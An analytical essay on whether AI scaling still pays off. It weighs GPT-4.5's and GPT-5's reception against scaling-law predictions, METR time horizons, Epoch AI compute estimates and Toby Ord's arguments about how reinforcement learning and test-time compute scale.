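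What one can do is work out how big an on-trend step should have looked. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a fall in loss of 0.093 between GPT-3's compute, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-4's. The next tenfold rise lowers the loss by only 0.028, or three tenths as much. The typical probability of the right token goes from 14.9 to 15.4 percent. (OpenAI's models learn from different text and split it into tokens differently, so the ratio matters more here than the values.)

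Forethought's essay cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Almost three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about two between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Even after allowing for this progress, the second step should have lowered the loss by only about a fifth as much as the first.

So the law roughly predicts what The Information reported, a gain far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg's comparison is harder to explain. One of the builders later said that OpenAI used each whole GPT number to mean about a hundredfold increase, according to excerpts in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. By that convention, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also tenfold. The law still predicts a smaller gain from the second tenfold step, but one about two thirds as large as the first, which users might not have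 found so disappointing.

The anonymous sources also said that Orion missed OpenAI's own target, which the law can't account for. "Desired performance" could have meant a projected loss, a coding score, or a product good enough to sell as GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. The one specific failure in Bloomberg's article was in coding, and the loss on general text is a poor measure of coding ability. Chen and the anonymous sources could therefore both have been right, if the loss was on target but some of the skills OpenAI cared about lagged behind.

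### What its builders said about data

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded discussion, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, between Altman and three of the people who built the model. They had started about two years earlier, aiming to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, according to the notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The training run was too large for a single cluster of chips, so they spread it over several, and hardware failures were frequent early on. For a while they also investigated what looked like several unrelated faults, until an engineer found a bug in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. Fixing that bug fixed all the faults.

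Apparently, none of this made the loss differ from what was predicted. The builders said GPT models have two defining features: developers can predict the loss in advance, and a lower loss makes a model more intelligent in ways that are hard to pin down. They said the "few extra bits" of improvement gave GPT-4.5 more common sense and a better feel for nuance and context.

A model that has memorised its test will look better than it is, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen most public tests. OpenAI therefore measured loss by testing how well the model predicted text that had never been public, and it preferred to use its own code. A low loss on that code can't come from memorising the test. But OpenAI's code is an unusual sample of text, and predicting it well doesn't guarantee that a model can write a working program.

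The builders said compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4. From GPT-4.5 onwards, they said, they were "much more data bound", at least for some kinds of data, and compute no longer limited the best models they could make. This is the closest thing to inside confirmation of the forecast that text would run out, and it came three years before the forecast's median date of 2028. However, the builders gave no token count and did not say which data had run short, though Bloomberg's sources had mentioned code.

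Lockwood, who works on supercomputers and transcribed much of the discussion, read it as an admission that more chips no longer bring a proportional gain in quality, and called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". More chips never brought a proportional gain, though, and the loss in the run the builders described matched the prediction. A shortage of data is a bigger problem for the next run, since another tenfold rise in compute requires about three times the text.

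The builders proposed getting models to learn more from the same text. They said researchers had spent decades saving compute but had barely started on saving data, where people are still far better than any model. They expected gains of "10% here, 20% there" to add up. About eight gains of 15 percent would make up for a threefold shortage of text. That sounds achievable, but the builders had no record of such gains, and they thought there was a limit to how deep an insight the current kind of model could draw from its data.

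### Predictable but expensive

Six weeks before the release, the philosopher Toby Ord had argued in *The Scaling Paradox*, his essay for Forethought, that a scaling law can hold perfectly and still be bad news. He started from the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The compute needed therefore grows with the 20th power of the improvement, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In a later interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had already managed one such halving, that the next would take another factor of a million, and that the one after that was probably out of reach. In his view, algorithmic progress doesn't change this, because a method that needs a third of the compute needs a third as much at every point on the curve, which doesn't change the curve's shape.

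The factor of a million depends on treating all of the loss as reducible. In the Chinchilla formula, most of the loss is irreducible, and halving the rest takes about 50 times the compute. Ord argues that the Chinchilla results look even worse than a power law because their curve flattens. But a curve approaching a floor has to flatten, even if each doubling of compute keeps cutting the distance to the floor by the same fraction.

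Ord's broader point still holds after this correction, and GPT-4.5 is a good example. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 had used about 70 times the compute of the one before, and Ord remarks that people in any other field would expect a 70-fold increase in resources to make a difference. GPT-4.5 had a smaller increase, at a point on the curve where each multiple of compute improves the model less, and few customers would pay its price. The scaling law could have held throughout, even though GPT-4.5 gained less than hoped.

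Ord doesn't conclude that scaling is a waste of money. Loss is only a technical measure, and a small fall in it might be worth a great deal if it lets a model do a job it couldn't do before. If revenue from each model pays for the next training run, a company can keep scaling until it runs out of power, chips or data. GPT-4.5 didn't bring in that much revenue as a product, at least not at its 2025 price.

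### The comparison with reasoning models

The main defence of GPT-4.5 is that people compared it with the wrong models. A commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found it very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It looked weak only beside newer models, many of which had been trained to reason.

A clean test of the effect of size would need four kinds of model: a small and a large base model, each with and without reasoning training. In early 2025 OpenAI sold all of these except the large model with reasoning training. GPT-4o was the smaller model without reasoning training, GPT-4.5 was the larger one without it, and o1 and o3-mini were reasoning models that were much cheaper to run than GPT-4.5. o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by 50 percentage points on competition mathematics, which showed how much reasoning training helps with mathematics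 but gave very little evidence about whether a larger base model was worth having.

Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. If so, a tenfold larger model without reasoning training should perform about as well overall as a smaller one that has it, ahead on some tests and behind on others. OpenAI's table shows roughly this pattern, with GPT-4.5 ahead on languages and freelance programming, and behind on mathematics and bug fixing. Epoch AI warns that its estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

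GPT-4.5 had far more knowledge than GPT-4o and scored nearly four times as high in competition mathematics, although neither model had reasoning training. Some of that gain may come from better data and methods instead of size, but there was clearly a benefit. This contradicts Andriy Burkov, a machine learning textbook author quoted by Willison, who argued that without reinforcement learning for reasoning, making a model larger "no longer provides benefits".

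OpenAI didn't teach the larger base model to reason, even if it was better than the smaller one. Epoch AI suggests that doing so would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning is slow and expensive with a very large model, and OpenAI was short of suitable training tasks and under pressure from competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies lacked the compute to enlarge pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers. OpenAI instead focused on post-training a smaller model, which became GPT-5.

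If this explanation is right, the sceptics are partly right too, because a model that is too expensive to post-train and serve is handicapped by its size, however low its loss. But that handicap depends on the price and speed of chips, which change from year to year, so it isn't evidence of a permanent limit. The lack of reasoning training also explains only why GPT-4.5 looked poor beside o3-mini. It doesn't explain why testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o only about six times in ten, since GPT-4o had no reasoning training either. The small gain that the scaling law predicts explains that result better.

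Meta had a similar experience with Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, which it previewed in April 2025 and then delayed. Epoch AI counts Behemoth among the few models trained with more than three times GPT-4's compute, and notes that it didn't clearly beat rival companies' best models on benchmarks. Behemoth is weaker evidence than GPT-4.5, because outsiders had only Meta's own scores, and the model may have trailed its rivals because Meta trained it less skilfully, even if the scaling law held.

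## GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so it was a poor test of whether scaling still worked. Many people treated it as one because each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used far more compute than the one before. The size of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 also depends on how one measures it.

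### The release

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for ordinary questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a program called a router that chose between them. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on how complex a request was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. Once users reached their usage limits, the router sent their requests to smaller versions of the models.

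Developers could use the reasoning model directly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists it at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 had cost 60 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output. OpenAI called GPT-5 its best model yet for coding and for long tasks that require tools. It compared GPT-5 with two of its models from April 2025, the reasoning model o3 and GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training.

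| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | – | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service with tools | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |
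| τ²-bench airline | Customer service with tools | 56.0% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| FActScore | False claims (lower is better) | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |
| LongFact-Objects | False claims (lower is better) | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.2% |

GPT-5 beat o3 on most of these tests, but often by only a few points. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5 made about 80 percent fewer factual errors than o3. That comparison overstates GPT-5's progress, because o3 made unusually many factual errors. On LongFact, the older GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as GPT-5.

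GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified leaves out 23 of the 500 problems because OpenAI couldn't run them reliably. If all 23 were counted as failures, the score would drop to 71.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days before GPT-5, scored 74.5 percent.

GPT-5's launch went badly. The router malfunctioned, some of OpenAI's charts were misleading, and the company removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored the older models for paying users. Expectations had also been building for a long time. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the Wall Street Journal reported delays in December 2024, Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February, and he announced a further delay in April.

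Experienced testers weren't very impressed either. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford described the mood among those he trusted as "meh", and cited a mathematician, Daniel Litt, who saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work. GPT-5 scored below Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier, on two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 came first on several overall rankings, but by small margins.

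Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes how quickly disappointment with GPT-5 led to claims about the whole field. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Two days after the release, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong".

### Epoch AI's comparison of the two steps

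OpenAI's table has no column for the original GPT-4, but Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For each step, it chose benchmarks often cited in the field at the time, preferring those on which the older model had scored poorly. It then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's and found large gains for both steps.

Choosing benchmarks this way makes large gains likely, because a test the old model did badly on leaves plenty of room for improvement, and people tend to cite tests on which new models are making progress. The comparison therefore can't establish which step was bigger. Epoch AI calls the method naive and the exercise subjective.

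It also points out that percentage points are an uneven measure, since going from 90 to 95 percent is arguably harder than going from 50 to 55. On the logistic curve behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, going from 90 to 95 takes 3.7 times as much added capability as going from 50 to 55.

Epoch AI couldn't find scores for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on three of the tests. It instead used a June 2023 update for graduate-level science and one set of mathematics problems, and a substantially revised April 2024 version for competition mathematics. If these later versions were stronger than the original, the figures understate how much OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI calls the figures a loose lower bound.

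New Scientist's comparison had the opposite bias. Its reporter, Alex Wilkins, wrote that GPT-5 gained less than GPT-4 had on many benchmarks. When Obsolete asked which ones, he named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86, and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. GPT-4 had gained 42 points, which left at most 14 for any later model to gain. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0 percent, GPT-4 scored 67, and GPT-5 scored 93.4. GPT-5's gain was smaller in points, but it failed only a fifth as many problems as GPT-4.

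METR's time horizon suits this comparison better because it puts all three models on one scale. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates from this that the horizon grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Obsolete takes such figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, while noting that GPT-5 came out after a shorter interval. Allowing for the interval removes the slowdown. The earlier 36-fold gain is 5.2 doublings over 34 months, or one about every 200 days. GPT-5's 25-fold gain is 4.6 doublings over 29 months, or one about every 190 days. If OpenAI had kept up GPT-5's pace for 34 months, the gain would have been about 42-fold.

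Even so, these figures don't show that progress sped up. Both steps are calculated from GPT-4's horizon, so an error in that estimate makes one step look too large and the other too small. METR's estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. If the true value was 4.5 minutes, both steps were about 30-fold.

### How the answer changes with the measure

METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and the estimated gap between the two models more than doubled. The new suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR (2026) re-estimated GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, a 61-fold difference.

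| Step | Task suite | Change in time horizon | Multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Original | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 36 | 200 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Original | 5.4 to 138 minutes | 25 | 190 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.5 to 214 minutes | 61 | 150 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Original | 94 to 138 minutes | 1.5 | 200 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | January 2026 | 121 to 214 minutes | 1.8 | 140 days |

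(The doubling times are rounded and assume steady growth between the release dates.)

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which lowered its estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The intervals remain wide, at 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Comparing opposite ends of these intervals gives a gain of between 17-fold and 300-fold, although both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions.

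The size of GPT-5's gain also depends on which version of GPT-4 it is compared with. A version from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the original suite, which would make the gain only 16-fold. On the new suite, that version scored 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the original GPT-4.

METR did not test GPT-3 on the new suite because doing so would have required major changes to the software through which models use tools. For its long-run trend, METR used the old estimates for early models and the new ones for later models. Doing the same here gives a 23-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, followed by the 61-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which reverses Epoch AI's order. But the new tasks might have changed GPT-3's horizon too, so this doesn't establish that the second step was larger.

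The ECI gives a gain closer to the original estimate. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which is 24.2 points above GPT-4. At roughly 5 points for each doubling of the time horizon, that corresponds to a 29-fold gain. (Epoch AI worked out this conversion when METR's original suite was still in use, so the agreement is partly built in.)

Epoch AI's index clearly shows that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but GPT-5 scored only 2.0 points above o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute per answer and that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5, 147.3 to 156.3, includes o3-pro's score, so the index doesn't establish that GPT-5 was better than o3-pro.

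Most of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 also came late. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year. In September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored about 11 points higher than GPT-4. The other 13 points came in the 11 months before GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with an average of 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

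### The case that progress had stalled

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article, the computer scientist Newport argues that the main source of progress has weakened. He attributes the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenAI pretraining larger models on more text. After GPT-4, he writes, companies kept scaling up but gained less, and they turned to post-training, which he compares to souping up a car instead of building a more powerful one. Scores on particular benchmarks kept rising, but he sees no more large leaps in practical ability, and he asks whether AI is about as good as it will get for a while.

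Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models, even though the 2025 models did better on benchmarks.

A 25-fold or 61-fold gain on METR's tasks doesn't refute this, since those tasks are mostly in software. Wildeford, who disagrees with Newport about the trend, similarly argues that benchmark scores in general can rise faster than broader ability, because reinforcement learning helps most on the tasks that are easiest to score. In his experience, GPT-5's writing got worse when it thought for longer. Obsolete, which also rejects the idea of a stall, mentions a METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while the programmers believe the tools are helping.

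Still, Marcus gave his impression of what companies say, and he compared models a year apart. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4, and Newport names no measure of usefulness on which the two are close. Altman claimed that business demand for OpenAI's models doubled after GPT-5's release. He had an interest in saying so, and a low price can raise demand for a model that is no better, but demand would be unlikely to double if customers saw no improvement.

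Scores on the ECI kept rising after GPT-5, contrary to the idea of a plateau. By April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.3, 11 points above GPT-5. This makes GPT-5 look like an ordinary point on a rising line, though it doesn't settle whether everyday work benefited as much as the index suggests.

### The case that progress was on trend

Wildeford's central forecast for GPT-5's time horizon, based on earlier models, was 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90 percent interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which was below his central forecast but within the interval. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that shortfall equals a little over two months of progress.

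A correct forecast is better evidence than a trend line fitted after the result. But the forecast's interval was wide enough to include a horizon of an hour and a half, which would have put GPT-5 about six months behind the central estimate. The result is therefore evidence against a complete standstill since early 2025, but much weaker evidence against a mild slowdown.

How GPT-5 compares with the trend also depends on the period used. On the original suite, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 109 days since the start of 2024. The step from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about 200 days, which fits the long-run trend but is slower than the recent one. On the new suite, the same step implies about 140 days, which is faster than the long-run trend but slower than the 89 days since 2024. METR's intervals are too wide for a single step of less than four months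 to show that the faster trend had ended.

Progress in 2025 led Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to expect powerful AI later than he had before. At the start of the year he had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August, but this didn't happen. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from about 50 percent to 45 percent.

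His timelines lengthened because he had previously taken seriously the chance of much faster progress, not because he thought progress had stalled. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, though he suspected that o3 had given it a one-time boost. He expected it to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Although GPT-5 prompted the post, he wrote in reply to a reader of the Redwood Research blog that the change in his timelines "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and reflected the year as a whole.

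Wildeford drew a similar lesson about reinforcement learning. After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people expected reasoning models to improve extremely fast. He argued that if that were possible, GPT-5 should have improved dramatically, and it didn't. He nevertheless kept his median date for artificial general intelligence at 2033. A reader pointed out that a result that matches the trend should mainly narrow one's uncertainty. For anyone who had considered both an imminent takeoff and a long plateau possible, GPT-5 should have made both less likely.

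### A gain spread over many releases

GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4, which was obsolete by the time GPT-5 came out. GPT-4 could handle 33,000 tokens at a time, and GPT-5 could handle 400,000. A million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. On one composite of benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Obsolete argues that GPT-5 still felt like a small step because critics compared it with models a few months old, whereas GPT-4's first users had compared it with much older technology.

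METR's original estimates fit this explanation well. Early users of ChatGPT had GPT-3.5, with a horizon of 36 seconds, so moving to GPT-4 gave them a ninefold increase. Subscribers who moved from o3 to GPT-5 got an increase of about 1.5 times. The larger step also changed what people could do with the models. Obsolete describes GPT-3.5 as little more than a proof of concept, while companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley put GPT-4 into their products.

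After GPT-4, new models took the lead so often that the improvement came in small steps. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks. Some of those changes came after GPT-5's release, but the pattern was well established by then.

OpenAI also chose which model to call GPT-5. Wildeford repeats a rumour that it had considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, and he thinks o1 would have deserved it. Obsolete would have picked o3. If OpenAI had given o3 the name on its release in April 2025, the gain over GPT-4 would have been 17-fold in 25 months, or one doubling every 185 days. That pace is nearly the same as the actual GPT-5's, but reviewers would have compared o3 with much weaker models.

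This explanation works best for people who had been using o3, but most people hadn't. Wildeford estimates that 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and many of them had been using GPT-4o. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.3 on the ECI, almost 21 points below GPT-5, so frequent releases can't explain why these users didn't see a leap.

Some users may not have seen GPT-5 at its best. Its ECI score is for the reasoning model, and Wildeford notes that free users apparently didn't get extended thinking. Older models also answered many everyday questions well enough that a better one made little visible difference. Wildeford makes this argument about LMArena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and says typical voters can't distinguish a good model from a great one.

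### How much compute went into GPT-5

Testing whether scaling still works requires comparing models that differ greatly in scale. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had broken OpenAI's pattern of using roughly a hundred times more compute for each whole-number GPT release, and had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI has published no figure for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels this estimate speculative in its database. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, that comes to 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with the estimates based on the model's cost. By these figures, GPT-4.5 used roughly two to nine times as much compute as GPT-5. GPT-5 used only 1.3 to 3.3 times as much as GPT-4, depending on which estimate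 for GPT-4 is right.

Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-5's training run was modest. Wildeford guessed from the model's speed that OpenAI had started from a base model the size of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and its low price also suggests this. Chips were also scarce. A hundredfold increase in compute would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work at the start of 2025.

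This makes a hundredfold increase in training compute very unlikely, but the evidence that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is weaker. A model's speed and price are some evidence of its size, but little evidence of how long its developer trained it. Training a small model can take a great deal of compute if the developer uses enough text or reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI also counts only the compute used in the final training run. It cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5 did. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the large model's compute should also count.

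In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt listed GPT-5 among several training runs "much bigger than GPT-4" that had not produced a very large jump. He also wrote that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a substantially better pretrained model. Both statements could be true if reinforcement learning took up much of the compute. But if Epoch AI's estimate is about right, "much bigger" is an exaggeration, and the lack of a large jump is weaker evidence about what a much bigger run would achieve.

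He also took OpenAI's choice of a modest base model as some evidence that it expected weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's account is compatible with this. Developers had typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training, so tripling post-training compute added very little to the total and helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to scale post-training first even if pretraining was still working exactly as the scaling law predicted.

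The scaling law predicts little improvement from such a small increase in compute. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 1.3 to 3.3 times the compute removes 5 to 19 percent of the reducible loss, while a hundredfold increase would remove 56 percent. GPT-5's reception is therefore almost no evidence of whether a hundredfold run would have disappointed. GPT-4.5 is the better test of larger pretraining runs, because OpenAI did scale that model up.

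GPT-5 probably had more than ten times GPT-4's effective compute. Forethought's essay cites a threefold yearly gain from better methods, which compounds to 14-fold over the 29 months between the two models. Multiplying this by the increase in training compute gives a total gain of 18-fold to 46-fold. By the same calculation, effective compute grew more than a thousandfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests grew only 36-fold, not much more than the 25-fold growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Either the threefold estimate leaves out much of what reasoning training added, or the same increase in effective compute doesn't always increase task length by the same factor.

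## Reasoning models and compute spent while answering

In September 2024, while OpenAI was still working on GPT-4.5, it released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning and longer answers, not from a bigger base model or more human text. If these methods can keep producing gains on their own, a shortage of text matters much less. But further gains might require too much compute, or reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities the model already had after pretraining.

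### How a model learns to reason

A base model can already write out its working, because its training text includes worked solutions, but it often stops early or builds on a mistake. Reasoning training uses problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical round. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, writing up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before each answer. A program then gives every attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calculates its advantage:

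advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at that problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training program makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Nobody marks the individual steps. Over many rounds, the model picks up whatever habits tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

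If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training therefore works only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

Answers tend to get longer during training. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *How well does RL scale?*, Toby Ord cites a chart for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 rounds of training, although DeepSeek wasn't trying to change the length. Longer answers help because the network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. By writing down intermediate results, the model can spread a hard problem over thousands of tokens.

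After this training, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute. On AIME mathematics problems, o1's accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent as OpenAI increased test-time compute a hundredfold, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. This trend must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

### Many attempts and a way to choose

A developer can also spend test-time compute on many separate attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

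pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of being right, 16 attempts include at least one right answer 56 percent of the time, and 100 attempts do so 99 percent of the time. But the user wants one answer, so the developer needs a way to choose among them. That is easy if a program can check each attempt, for instance by running tests on code. Otherwise the developer can take the most common answer or train another model to score the attempts. The most common answer will be wrong when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

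The chance of solving a problem in one attempt varies widely across a benchmark, and k attempts mostly solve the problems where that chance is above about 1/k. If about as many problems have a 1 in 10 chance as have a 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of additional problems, which gives another logarithmic curve. The curve flattens once the remaining problems have almost no chance of being solved.

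### What o1 and o3 gained, and at what price

OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved about 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME and o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83 percent, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent.

Reinforcement learning improved the model even when its answers stayed the same length. But in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to longer answers, which were about 30 times as long in his example. The training added only about 1 percent to the cost of the base model.

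In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, which ARC Prize tested on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent, while o3 scored 75.7 percent with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The larger number of attempts took 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the errors. ARC Prize first estimated that six attempts cost about $20 a puzzle, which implies about $3,400 for 1,024. It later thought the true costs might be ten times higher. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles, so not all of the gain over GPT-4o came from better general reasoning.

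In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a task. Even by ARC Prize's first estimates of o3's costs, that is about 40 times cheaper than o3's lower setting and over 6,000 times cheaper than its higher one, and Gemini made far fewer errors than either. Developers had been able to practise on the public puzzles for years, so prices for less familiar tasks may have fallen more slowly. Still, o3 was so expensive largely because it was the first to reach its score, which made its cost a poor guide to what the same score would cost later.

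### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one plotting AIME accuracy against test-time compute and the other against reinforcement learning compute. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in each, accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with test-time compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with reinforcement learning. Because the second slope is half as steep, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A chart from the launch of o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

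He then added pretraining to the comparison, using outside estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute.

| Gain | Test-time compute | Reinforcement learning compute | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 3 times | 10 times | – |
| AIME from 20% to 80% | 100 times | 10,000 times | – |
| One whole GPT number | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |

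The bottom row is the least certain because it combines two rough ratios and extends them over several orders of magnitude. If 100 times the test-time compute helped as much as 100 times the pretraining compute, the estimate for reinforcement learning would fall from a million to 10,000.

One reason reinforcement learning scales poorly may be that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may get only a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does.

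Developers could ignore this inefficiency while reinforcement learning used little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute on it for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, as on pretraining. But once developers use equal compute for both, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought developers might be able to afford another tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, but that scaling would no longer be cheap after that.

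### How firm the ratios are

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that developers often get more from adding test-time compute than from adding reinforcement learning, at least on tasks the model can already solve. But it doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and Ord read the slopes from only a few points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although these experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3.

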